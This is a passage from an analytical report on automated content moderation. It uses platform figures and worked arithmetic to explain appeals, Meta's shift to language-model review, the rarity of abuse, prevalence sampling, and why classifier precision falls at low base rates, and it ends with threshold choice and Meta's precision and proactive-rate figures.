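Removal may also add a strike to the author's account, and repeated strikes can lead to posting limits or a ban. Some users get more wrongful strikes than others. Suppose a classifier misreads 1% of the harmless comments written in a certain dialect. A speaker of that dialect who posts 20 comments a day would get about six wrongful strikes a month, while one who posts once a week would get roughly one every two years. The Board warns that automated systems work so quickly that an account can accumulate enough violations to be disabled.

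### Appeals

An appeal can give the platform information that the classifier didn't have, if the author is able to explain the post. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules. About 80% of the users who appealed chose a new option to explain their post. One in five of them said it was meant to raise awareness, and one in three said it was a joke. Some of these explanations were surely excuses, but such explanations can help reviewers recognise quotation and irony.

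A user's explanation in an appeal makes no difference if nobody considers it. During the war in Gaza, Meta's software removed a video of the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital, then rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score, without human review. Automated appeals like this provide little protection, because whatever misled the classifier the first time is still in the post.

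Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. But *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that people whose accounts Meta had deleted by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. Both claims may be true if many appeals end before they reach a person.

Users in the EU can also take a dispute outside the company. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It accepts complaints about content left up as well as content taken down, so it can correct both kinds of error. Most figures on internal appeals mainly show wrongful removals, and only those that someone contested.

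### How much of the work is automatic

According to Meta's figures, software carried out 81% of Facebook's removals of ordinary posts and comments in the EU in the first half of 2025, but the share varied greatly from rule to rule.

| Rule | Items removed | Removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.94 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.88 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.92 million | 49% |
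| Bullying and harassment | 1.36 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.68 million | 11% |
| All rules, including others | 23.80 million | 81% |

Spam made up nearly half the total, and without it the automatic share falls to 66%. For bullying, classifiers may have found many of the posts, but people made most of the decisions to remove them.

In the first quarter of 2026, TikTok removed 184.0 million videos worldwide. IT-Online reports that software took down 178.0 million of them, or 97%. The share had been 87% one quarter earlier. Removals by other means fell from 22.7 million to 6.0 million between the two quarters. Reinstatements equalled about 4.8% of removals in both quarters, so the increase in automation brought no obvious rise in acknowledged mistakes. But some videos may be reinstated in a later quarter, and many users never appeal.

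Those totals cover videos, across every kind of rule. TikTok's EU figures for July to December 2025 were its first to include comments. According to Global Dating Insights, TikTok's systems handled 93.8% of all violating content in the EU without human review, but that figure also includes advertisements and product listings.

On Reddit, each forum's volunteer moderators can write rules for a tool called AutoModerator, such as one that holds any comment containing a certain word until a moderator approves it. A badly written rule will repeat its mistake on every matching comment, but usually only in that forum. A newspaper with a few hundred comments a day could have a person approve every one. It might use toxicity scores to group the comments most likely to be harmless for quick approval, leaving more time to review heated arguments.

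### Meta's move to language models

For years, Facebook had used software for the first review of only some types of violation, such as spam. In 2020, King and Gotimer announced that software would review all types first, but would remove a post automatically only when a violation was extremely likely. Human reviewers would see fewer minor reports and spend more time on appeals and on training and checking the software. The two directors named bullying as an area that still needed people, and the 15% figure for 2025 suggests that it still did.

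Meta announced a larger change in March 2026, a little over a year after it loosened its rules and narrowed its automated enforcement. It said it would introduce "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that these vendors include Accenture, whose staff review posts for Meta, and that the new tools use large language models.

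The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. The size of this expansion is hard to judge because the first figure counts people and the second counts languages. Neither figure measures how accurate the systems are in any language.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes how the company tests a system before letting it take over from existing methods. Meta compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and requires it to meet accuracy standards. The system must consistently outperform existing methods in all the tests, and Meta continues to monitor it afterwards. These conditions are sensible, but the announcement gives no figures for the standards, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they are. People still write the policies, train and evaluate the systems, and make the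 decisions with the most serious consequences, including whether to inform the police.

The published results are impressive, but none covers harassment or hate speech. One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. Another found more than twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. A third cut user reports of accounts impersonating prominent people by 80%. An earlier test, reported in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), also involved celebrity impersonation. Success on scams may not carry over to harassment or hate speech, because the same words can be a cruel remark or a joke between friends, whereas Meta's software could recognise a fake sporting goods shop by its logo, prices and web address.

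By June 2026, language models had replaced half of Meta's requests for human review, according to a Financial Times report described in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to have the models handle nine in ten tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. This plan is narrower than the headline *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) suggests.

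The models learned partly from human reviewers' decisions on appeals. With fewer reviewers, Meta will have fewer new decisions to train on, unless it assigns people to make them. This matters most for abuse, because slang and coded insults change often.

Some Meta employees say the company is moving too fast. In November 2026, employees told the Guardian that the systems often misunderstood nuance, particularly outside English, and that some teams had only half their former staff (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta rejected the criticism and said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both sides could be right, because Meta's figures are averages and don't show how the systems perform under each rule or in each language.

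Early results for Facebook as a whole show that nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the drop to language models closing gaps in enforcement. Meta reported no comparable drop for bullying or hateful conduct.

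## How rare abuse is, and what that does to precision

Bullying and hateful conduct are rare on Facebook by Meta's own count. Bullying and harassment accounted for 0.07–0.08% of views in the first three months of 2025, or seven to eight in every 10,000, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Benjamin Good of Meta told an Australian royal commission in July 2026 that hateful conduct makes up roughly 0.02% of content, according to Michael West Media's *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta*. In its figures for the first half of 2026, Meta described prevalence as consistent in most areas, and neither of the two exceptions it named was bullying or hateful conduct.

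Rates this low make it hard for a classifier to achieve high precision. When nearly every post is harmless, a classifier that wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones can still flag several of them for each abusive post it finds.

### Posts and views

The clearest per-post figures come from Twitter. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label a representative sample of the public tweets from one day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful and 0.025% were violent hate speech. These shares are lower than many users believe, but they amounted to about 225,000 hateful original tweets in a day (95% confidence interval 202,000 to 250,000), including about 11,000 with violent hate speech (7,700 to 15,200). A typical user reading tweets in chronological order would have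 seen a hateful one about every two days and a violent hateful one about every three weeks.

Twitter's 0.29% and Facebook's 0.02% measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show that Twitter had more than 14 times as much hate as Facebook has now.

The Twitter figure is a share of tweets, while Meta's is a share of views. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) explains that a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once. If three posts in every 1,000 are hateful but each gets a fifth of the average audience, hateful posts account for 0.06% of views. If each gets five times the average audience, they account for 1.5%.

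The timing also differs. Tonneau and colleagues used tweets collected ten minutes after publication, when Twitter had had little time to remove anything. Meta measures what people still see after moderation. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), Meta writes that prevalence covers "what violating content people see because we missed it". It also includes views a post receives before a reviewer gets to it. Faster removal would therefore lower Meta's figure even if people wrote as much hate as before, but would barely change a count taken ten minutes after posting.

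Finally, the two figures depend on different rules, and Meta's bullying figure leaves out a good deal of bullying because Meta counts only violations that a reviewer can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context. A long series of mild insults to one person would probably not appear in the figure. Davis and Bhattacharyya acknowledged this limit in *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* when they published Meta's first bullying figures, which were 0.14–0.15% of views on Facebook and 0.05–0.06% on Instagram.

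Abuse can be common in one place even when it is rare on average. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) describes a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that threats against American lawmakers rose sharply on Facebook after Meta relaxed its moderation. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025". Both claims can be true, because comments on politicians' pages are a tiny part of what Facebook's users see, and threats fall under a different rule from hateful conduct.

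A small percentage can also be a large number. *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* cites a calculation that every 100,000 Australian Facebook users see hateful material 577,430 times a year. Its publisher, the Online Hate Prevention Institute, is a critic of Meta and thinks the percentage makes the problem look too small to matter. The same figure works out to about six views per person a year, or one every nine weeks. Both descriptions are correct, but an average of six could mean that most users see none and a minority see a great deal.

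### Estimating a rare share

Nobody can label every post, so platforms estimate prevalence from samples. The simplest method is to draw posts at random, have people label them and work out the share that break a rule. To estimate prevalence by views, the platform draws views at random instead.

A random sample contains very little abuse. Of 1,000 random tweets from the day that Tonneau and colleagues studied, about three would be hateful, and there is a 78% chance that none would be violent hate speech. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, describes the same problem at YouTube, where random samples usually contained no videos with the rarer kinds of violation.

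Liu's rule of thumb is that an estimate needs roughly 100 violating items to keep its relative error within 20%. The number of rare items in a random sample varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about the square root of the number expected. With 100 expected, the standard deviation is 10, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard deviations, or 20%, either way. Finding 100 hateful tweets at a prevalence of 0.29% takes a sample of about 34,500, and finding 100 violent ones at 0.025% takes 400,000. Halving the error requires samples four times as large. These requirements help explain why Tonneau and colleagues needed 1.6 million labels on 540,000 tweets.

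Platforms reduce the amount of labelling needed through importance sampling, which uses classifier scores to choose the sample. They label a larger fraction of the high-scoring posts, where abuse is more common, and give each of those posts less weight in the estimate to compensate. Labellers still decide whether each sampled post is abusive, and an abusive post that wrongly gets a low score still has some chance of being selected.

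The gain in precision can be small. Suppose a platform has a million posts, 2,900 of them hateful, and half of the hateful posts are among the 32,000 with the highest scores. If the platform can label 20,000 posts, a random sample would find about 58 hateful ones. A sample of 10,000 high-scoring and 10,000 low-scoring posts would find about 468, but the estimate would be no more precise. Only about 15 of the 468 would come from the low-scoring group, where each sampled post represents 97 on the platform, so finding one or two more by chance would noticeably change the estimate.

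Liu shows that the best sampling rate for each score is proportional to the square root of the expected share of abuse at that score. In this example, abuse is about 30 times as common among the high-scoring posts, so the platform should sample them at about 5.5 times the rate of low-scoring posts. It would label about 3,100 high-scoring and 16,900 low-scoring posts, and the confidence interval would be 18% narrower than with a random sample.

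*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that Pinterest, the image-sharing service, has used daily for more than a year. The chance of selecting an image is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score. Compared with sampling by views alone, this made violating images 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. In a simulation, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. But giving the score much more weight, so that the chance of selection rose with its fourth power, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as before.

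Missing labels can also distort the estimate. If violating videos take longer to check, and analysts leave out the videos that reviewers haven't finished, the estimate will be too low. Liu advises waiting until few labels are missing.

### How labelling changes move the figure

All of this assumes that the labels are right. For rare abuse, a tiny error rate among the labellers can matter more than the size of the sample. Dobi and colleagues give the relationship:

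measured prevalence = *r* × true prevalence + *f* × (1 − true prevalence),

where *r* is the share of violating items that the labeller recognises and *f* is the share of harmless items that the labeller wrongly marks as violating.

If the true prevalence of violations is 0.1%, even a labeller who recognises 90% of them and wrongly marks only one harmless item in 1,000 will measure a prevalence of 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure. The correctly marked violations make up 0.09% of all items and the mistakes make up about another 0.1%, so more than half of the supposed violations are harmless.

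If the platform knows both error rates, it can reverse the calculation:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*).

Here that gives (0.19% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), which is 0.1% again. Measuring *f* accurately enough is hard. When *f* is 0.1%, only one harmless item in a thousand is wrongly marked, so estimating it takes thousands of carefully checked harmless items. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction only when *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the labeller's bias is large enough to be mistaken for a real trend. They also note that the wrongly marked items on Pinterest are usually borderline and rarely innocuous.

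Meta's published figure for bullying on Facebook rose in early 2025 by about one view in 10,000, from an earlier 0.06–0.07% of views. Meta attributed the rise to a burst of violating posts in March. But the figure would have risen by the same amount if reviewers had started wrongly marking one more harmless item in every 10,000 as bullying.

Meta has several times attributed a rise in the measured prevalence of violating content to changes in its labelling. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed an increase in violent and graphic content on Facebook to better-trained labellers recognising more of it. A year later, *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed an apparent increase in nudity on Instagram to improved measurement, not an actual increase in views. In the third quarter of 2025, bullying rose on Facebook, and nudity and graphic content rose on both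 Facebook and Instagram. Meta attributed these rises largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows. It gave the same reason when nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views in the fourth quarter.

These explanations are plausible, given how sensitive the figures are. They also mean the series can't show small real changes that coincide with a change in reviewer training. A platform can solve this by having newly trained reviewers relabel an old sample, since any difference between the two sets of labels must come from the reviewers. Pinterest periodically relabels old samples for this purpose.

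In March 2026, Meta announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The next report showed the fall in nudity on Facebook. Meta said the fall happened because language models had improved enforcement. That may well be right, but the way Meta measured prevalence was due to change at the same time.

Dobi and colleagues found that language models cut the cost of labelling by more than 90% and the time by a factor of about 15, with decisions of similar quality to those of human reviewers. Pinterest can therefore estimate prevalence daily, where human review allowed only monthly or quarterly figures. These estimates can mislead if a platform uses the same model to enforce a rule and to measure violations of it. If the model missed a new coded insult, it would leave the posts up and then count them as harmless, so prevalence would seem to fall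 as the insult spread. Pinterest keeps the labelling model separate from its enforcement models and sends a random part of each sample to human reviewers.

Outsiders can't tell whether Meta's published figure for hate on Facebook is too high or too low without knowing how often its labellers miss hateful views and how often they wrongly mark harmless ones. The Online Hate Prevention Institute argues that the true level must be higher than the figure because Meta fails to recognise much of the hate that users report. Meta may well miss much of it, but harmless views wrongly marked as hateful could offset the hateful views missed. If 0.02% of views were hateful, and labellers recognised only half of these but also wrongly marked one harmless view in 10,000, the measured figure would be 0.01% plus 0.01%, which equals the true rate.

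### From prevalence to precision

The same arithmetic applies to a classifier that removes posts. Out of *N* posts, the number of abusive ones is *N* × prevalence, and the classifier correctly flags a share of them equal to its recall. The number of harmless posts is *N* × (1 − prevalence), and the classifier wrongly flags a share of them equal to its false positive rate. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels out *N* and leaves

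precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)).

The table applies this formula to a classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, first on a platform with as much hate as Twitter had in 2022 and then on a test set that is one-third hateful.

| | Platform | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| Hateful posts | 2,900 | 1,000 |
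| Correct flags | 2,320 | 800 |
| Harmless posts | 997,100 | 2,000 |
| Wrong flags | 9,971 | 20 |
| **Precision** | **19%** | **98%** |

The classifier is equally good at telling hateful posts from harmless ones in both columns. But the platform has 344 harmless posts for every hateful one, while the test set has two, so on the platform the classifier wrongly flags far more harmless posts for each hateful one it catches. For violent hate, which makes up 0.025% of posts, precision would be only 2%.

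If the classifier caught every hateful post on the platform, precision would rise only from 19% to 22.5%. Halving the false positive rate to 0.5% would raise it to 32%. To reach 90% precision while still catching 80% of the hate, the classifier could wrongly flag only 258 of the 997,100 harmless posts, a false positive rate of about 0.026%, or one in 3,900.

Many published tests use datasets with a high share of abuse, because random posts contain too little to test on. In the comparison by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, half of the Civil Comments test set was abusive, and Perspective's error rates on it mean a precision of 96%. In the whole collection, where 8% of comments were toxic, the same error rates would give a precision of 68%. If abuse were as rare as hate was on Twitter, they would give 6.5%. Moderating toxicity is therefore easier than moderating only hate speech, which is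 rarer.

### Why a high AUC can hide the problem

Researchers often summarise a classifier by its AUC, the area under the ROC curve. This curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Recall depends only on the abusive posts, and the false positive rate depends only on the harmless ones. If a test set had 100 times as many harmless posts of the same kinds, the curve and the AUC would stay the same, but there would be 100 times as many wrong flags.

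A precision-recall curve replaces the false positive rate with precision, which depends on the mix of hateful and harmless posts. The table below gives values from both curves for an invented classifier. Its scores for hateful and harmless posts follow separate bell curves of equal width, placed so that it again has 80% recall at a 1% false positive rate, and its AUC is 0.987.

| False positive rate | Recall | Precision, one-third hateful | Precision, 0.29% hateful |
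|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 90% | 5% |
| 1% | 80% | 98% | 19% |
| 0.17% | 59% | 99.4% | 50% |
| 0.009% | 28% | 99.9% | 90% |

The first two columns are points on the ROC curve, and they look good because the classifier can catch 94% of the hate while wrongly flagging only 5% of harmless posts. Precision on the test set is at least 90% at all of these thresholds. On the platform, however, the operator must either accept many false accusations to catch most of the hate or miss nearly three-quarters of it to keep false accusations few.

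This is hard to see on a ROC curve because the useful thresholds all lie close to its left edge. Those that give a precision above 50% on the platform take up less than 0.2% of the horizontal axis. AUC and precision also have different baselines. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 at any prevalence, but its precision equals the prevalence, which is 0.29% here. A precision of 19% is therefore about 65 times better than chance, even though more than four in five flags are wrong.

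The classifier that Wulczyn and colleagues trained on Wikipedia comments had an AUC of 0.966. If its scores followed bell curves, it would catch about 60% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Precision would then be 89% in their enriched data, where 11.7% of comments were attacks, but 35% in ordinary Wikipedia discussion, where 0.9% were. Tonneau and colleagues drew precision-recall curves from representative tweets and found no threshold in any language that gave both high precision and high recall.

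### Correcting a score for a new base rate

Rarity also changes what a single score means. If a classifier is calibrated, 90% of the posts it scores at 0.9 are abusive. But calibration holds only for a particular mix of posts. Liu points out that developers often train classifiers on data with extra violating examples, so the scores match the frequency of violations in the training data but overstate how often violations occur on the platform.

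The correction is easiest with odds, here the probability that a post is abusive divided by the probability that it is not. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If the classifier was calibrated where 10% of posts are abusive, the odds before scoring were 1 to 9, so the post's content multiplied them by 81. On a platform where 0.29% of posts are abusive, the starting odds are 1 to 344. Multiplying these by 81 gives odds of 0.235 to 1, or a probability of about 0.19.

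In general, if *s* is the score, *p* the old prevalence and *q* the new one,

corrected score = *sq*/*p* ÷ [*sq*/*p* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)].

With the same two base rates, other scores change as follows.

| Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 0.997 | 0.90 |

To remove only posts with at least a 90% chance of being hateful, a platform would have to set its threshold at 0.997 on the original scale. Near the top of that scale, small differences in score correspond to large differences in probability, so rounding scores to two decimal places loses most of that information.

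In the tweets that Vidgen and colleagues studied, a Perspective score of 0.7 corresponded to only about a 0.2 probability of toxicity. A different base rate may partly explain this gap. If Jigsaw calibrated the model on a set of comments in which half were toxic, a toxicity rate of about 10% among the tweets would be enough to produce it.

The correction doesn't change the order of the posts, so a platform that uses scores only to rank posts for review doesn't need it. It also assumes that the harmless posts in the new setting are the same sort as those in the old setting, only more numerous, and this is often false. Tonneau and colleagues found that language that is offensive but not hateful is far more common in real tweets than in the usual test sets, and classifiers easily mistake it for hate. In that case even 0.19 is too high. Labelling a random sample of the platform's own posts at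 each level of the score avoids the assumption but requires the large samples described above.

### Where precision is higher

Automated removal can still be accurate. The invented classifier with the AUC of 0.987 reached 90% precision at its strictest threshold, but it missed 72% of the hate. In 2025, Meta also accepted more missed abuse in exchange for fewer mistaken removals. In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day, not counting its actions against large-scale spam attacks, and estimated that one or two in ten removals were mistakes. It then raised the thresholds of its automated systems, turned off some that made too many mistakes and sometimes required several layers of review. By its own estimate, it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025.

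Meta now publishes its precision for all rules combined, which was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), reviewers relabel samples of removed content, sometimes with two people judging each item and a third settling disagreements. Precision takes much less work to estimate than prevalence or recall, because the platform only has to sample from what it removed. At 90% precision, 1,000 relabelled items give a margin of error of about two percentage points. To estimate recall, the platform would also have to find the abuse it had left up among a vastly larger number of harmless posts.

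The combined precision figure is a poor guide to precision for hate speech or bullying. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items each quarter but fewer than 10 million items that incite violence, so it would be wrong to apply the precision for spam to the smaller category. If a platform removed 300 million spam posts with 92% precision and 5 million hateful posts with 50% precision, its overall precision would still be 91%. Meta measures precision separately for such categories when it estimates the total number of wrongful removals.

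Precision is also higher where abuse is more common. A classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 42% on random Wikipedia comments, but 94% on those that Wulczyn and colleagues took from around the time of a user's block, where 16.9% were attacks. Precision would also be higher in a thread where a quarrel has broken out. A platform could therefore act at a lower score in such places and be right just as often, although it would also be more likely to act against a harmless comment because of the comments around it.

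Sending only the highest-scoring posts to human reviewers raises the reviewers' precision, because hateful posts are more common among them. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. At a prevalence of 0.29%, about 4.5% of that group would be hateful, roughly 16 times the share on the whole platform. A reviewer who recognises 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would have a precision of 19% on random posts but 79% on this queue. The 79% is probably optimistic, because the harmless posts in the queue are the ones that look most like hate and may mislead people too. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 5% of them, precision would drop to 43%.

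## Choosing a threshold

A platform that removes posts automatically has to decide how many wrongful removals it will accept for each abusive post it catches. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that kept both wrongful removals and missed abuse low on real tweets, so the platform has to decide how bad each error is relative to the other. A short calculation then gives the threshold.

### The cost rule

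Suppose a classifier is calibrated for the site, so that a post with a score of *p* has a probability *p* of being abusive. Let C_FP be the cost of removing a harmless post (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of leaving an abusive one up (a false negative). Removal is a mistake only if the post is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Leaving the post up is a mistake only if it is abusive, so the expected cost of that is *p* × C_FN. Removal is the cheaper choice when

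(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

If a wrongful removal is four times as harmful as a miss, the threshold is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. The bus lane comment scored 0.83. On a site that forbids insults, the expected harm is 0.17 × 4 = 0.68 for deleting it and 0.83 for leaving it up, so the site should delete it, though the margin is small. If the comment had scored 0.75, the expected harm would be 1.00 for deleting it and 0.75 for leaving it up, so it should stay.

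The right threshold depends only on how bad a wrongful removal is relative to a miss, and anyone who knows a platform's threshold can work out that ratio. A platform with a threshold of 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad, and one with a threshold of 0.95 treats a wrongful removal as 19 times as bad as a miss. When Meta raised its thresholds in 2025, it in effect gave more weight to wrongful removals. For threats of violence, an operator might consider a miss four times as bad as a wrongful removal, which puts the threshold at 0.2.

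The share of abuse on the site doesn't appear in the rule because a calibrated score already reflects it. If the score was calibrated on data in which abuse is more common than on the site, the operator has to correct the score before applying the rule.

Weighing the two kinds of error is hard because nobody has a common unit for the harm of removing a joke and the harm of leaving up a slur. These harms also vary from post to post. Missing an abusive post does more harm if thousands of people read it or if it frightens someone into leaving their home, and a toxicity score doesn't measure either of these things.

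### The posts just above the line

With a threshold of 0.8, posts that barely qualify for removal are abusive 80% of the time. Most removed posts score higher than that, so the precision across all removals is above 80%. The table shows the results for an invented platform as it lowers its threshold one step at a time.

| Score | Posts | Abusive | Precision at this score | Precision of all removals so far |
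|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 700 | 693 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 200 | 180 | 90% | 97% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 80% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 92% |

If a wrongful removal does four times as much harm as a miss, the platform should lower its threshold no further than 0.8. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 would remove 60 more abusive posts, preventing 60 units of harm, but also 40 more harmless ones, causing 160. Precision across all removals would fall only from 95% to 92%, so the platform could still truthfully announce that more than nine in ten of its removals were correct. Removing 1,000 easily recognised spam posts with 99% precision would raise the overall figure back to 95% without improving any decisions about abuse.

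A sample of all removals consists mostly of easy cases, so to check a threshold, a platform needs to relabel posts that score just above it.

### A threshold for each action

Platforms can also take milder actions than removal, which do less damage when applied to a harmless post but prevent less harm when the post is abusive, since a demoted threat still reaches some readers. Suppose a platform can take one action per post and estimates the following effects, in units of the harm done by one missed abusive post.

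| Action | Harm prevented if the post is abusive | Harm done if it is harmless | Best choice for scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | below 0.17 |
| Warning to the author | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.17 to 0.55 |
| Demotion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 to 0.875 |
| Removal | 1 | 4 | above 0.875 |

The last column comes from comparing each action with the next. Compared with demotion, removal prevents 0.5 more harm if the post is abusive and causes 3.5 more harm if it is harmless. Removal is therefore better only when 0.5*p* exceeds 3.5(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 0.875. The threshold for removal was 0.8 when the only alternative was to do nothing. With demotion available, the platform should demote the bus lane comment instead of deleting it.

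*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a simulated moderator. Each action has a range of severity for which it is proportionate, and the moderator is penalised by the square of the distance outside that range. The ranges can overlap, and the moderator may go outside one if the expected benefit to the platform is large enough. In the simulations, moderators that adjusted to the state of the platform used severe actions more selectively than the alternatives and recovered better after a sudden surge of harmful posts.

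Tessa and colleagues suggest a post's toxicity score as one possible measure of its severity. This would be risky in practice, because a mild insult can score high if nearly every rater finds it rude.

### When people check the software's choices

Sending a post to a reviewer also has its own threshold. Suppose a classifier queues 1,000 posts for review and 200 of them are abusive. Reviewers remove 90% of the abusive posts and mistakenly remove 5% of the harmless ones, which comes to 180 abusive posts and 40 harmless ones. So 180 of the 220 removals are correct, a precision of about 82%. Deleting the whole queue without review would have a precision of 20%.

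The result depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers condemn 5% of harmless posts. If tired or hurried reviewers condemn 10%, precision falls to 69%. A platform could require a second reviewer to agree before it removes anything. If the two reviewers made their mistakes independently, the platform would remove 162 abusive posts and two harmless ones, for a precision of 99%. In practice, a quoted slur that misleads one reviewer is likely to mislead the other, so the gain would be smaller. Review also can't catch abuse that never enters the queue. If half of the site's abusive posts scored too low to enter it, a single round of review would catch 45% of all abusive posts on the site.

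The same calculation can be used to decide which posts people should review. If a wrongful removal still counts as 4 units of harm and a miss as 1, reviewing a post prevents 0.9*p* of harm on average and causes 0.05 × 4 × (1 − *p*), so review does more good than harm when *p* is above 0.18. If the wages and strain of each review count as another 0.1, that threshold rises to 0.27. Automatic removal becomes better than review when *p* is above 0.95, because the software is then so likely to be right that a reviewer adds little.

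Few platforms have enough reviewers to check every post that scores between 0.27 and 0.95. If 10,000 posts a day fall in that range and reviewers can check only 4,000, the platform has to raise the lower threshold, perhaps to 0.64, until the queue fits. Capacity then sets the threshold instead of costs. If twice as many posts arrive on Friday as on Monday, the threshold rises again, and some comments that moderators would have checked on Monday get no review, although nobody has changed the policy.

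A shortage of reviewers is also a reason to lower the upper threshold, where automatic removal begins. Each review is now more valuable, so the platform should use fewer of them on posts that are almost certainly abusive. In this example, if review starts at a score of 0.64, automatic removal should start at about 0.85. With no reviewers, the two thresholds meet at 0.8. A platform that loses its reviewers therefore has a reason to remove more posts automatically and accept more mistakes, even if it considers each kind of mistake as harmful as before.

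### YouTube in 2020

In March 2020, the pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers out of the office, so the company announced that software would remove more videos without human review and that some of these removals would be wrong. It also said it would generally not issue strikes for these removals unless it was highly confident of a violation, so mistaken removals did less harm to uploaders.

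| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

YouTube said it had accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where it considered misses especially harmful. Removals in those areas more than tripled.

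The change between the quarters gives a rough idea of how accurate the additional removals were. Appeals rose by about 160,000 and reinstatements by about 120,000, three-quarters as much. This suggests that the additional removals were much less accurate than the average removal. But uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals in each quarter, and people who think they have been wronged are more likely to appeal. The figures also cover removals under every rule, so they can't show how many harmless videos the software mistook for hate or harassment.

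To judge whether YouTube made the wrong choice, one would need to know how many harmful videos the software caught that the remaining reviewers would have reached too late, and YouTube published no such estimate. In September 2020 it told the Financial Times that it was bringing back more human moderators because the software had removed too much.

### What Meta's precision figures cover

Meta first published its precision for Facebook and Instagram in December 2025. It estimated that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct in the third quarter of that year. At the end of June 2026, the figures were around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram.

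Meta also described the same mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything people had posted. Both descriptions can be correct, because the first compares mistakes with removals and the second compares them with all content. Nearly all content is harmless, so the second is close to a false positive rate.

These figures aren't specific to abuse, because Meta's *Cross-Policy Data* combines precision across policies, including spam. Instagram's improvement might therefore reflect a larger share of easy cases rather than fewer mistakes. Meta says the estimate covers "the majority of enforcement actions", including those by human reviewers, but its description of the method doesn't list the actions left out.

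The estimate is also a share of content, so it gives little idea of how often Meta wrongly disables an account. In the EU in the first half of 2025, Meta disabled 108.7 million Facebook accounts, mostly automatically and mostly under its account integrity rules, which cover fake accounts among other things. It received 3.8 million complaints about disabled accounts and restored about 862,000 after complaints.

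A system's precision does not indicate its recall. If Facebook removed only posts that repeated a known slur, its precision might be excellent, but it would miss every other kind of abuse. Meta publishes prevalence, which gives some idea of how much abuse people still see, but it does not regularly publish the share of abusive posts that its systems catch worldwide.

### Why a proactive rate of 97% can go with a recall of 4%

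For years, companies reported a proactive rate instead of recall. Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech was about 97% in 2021. That autumn, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed documents in which the company's staff estimated that it acted on as little as 3–5% of hate on the platform and about 0.6% of violence and incitement.

Both sets of figures can be true. If Facebook had acted on 400 of 10,000 hateful items and found 388 of those before any user reported them, its proactive rate would have been 97% and its recall 4%. The proactive rate would even rise if users stopped reporting hate, because fewer removals would begin with a report.

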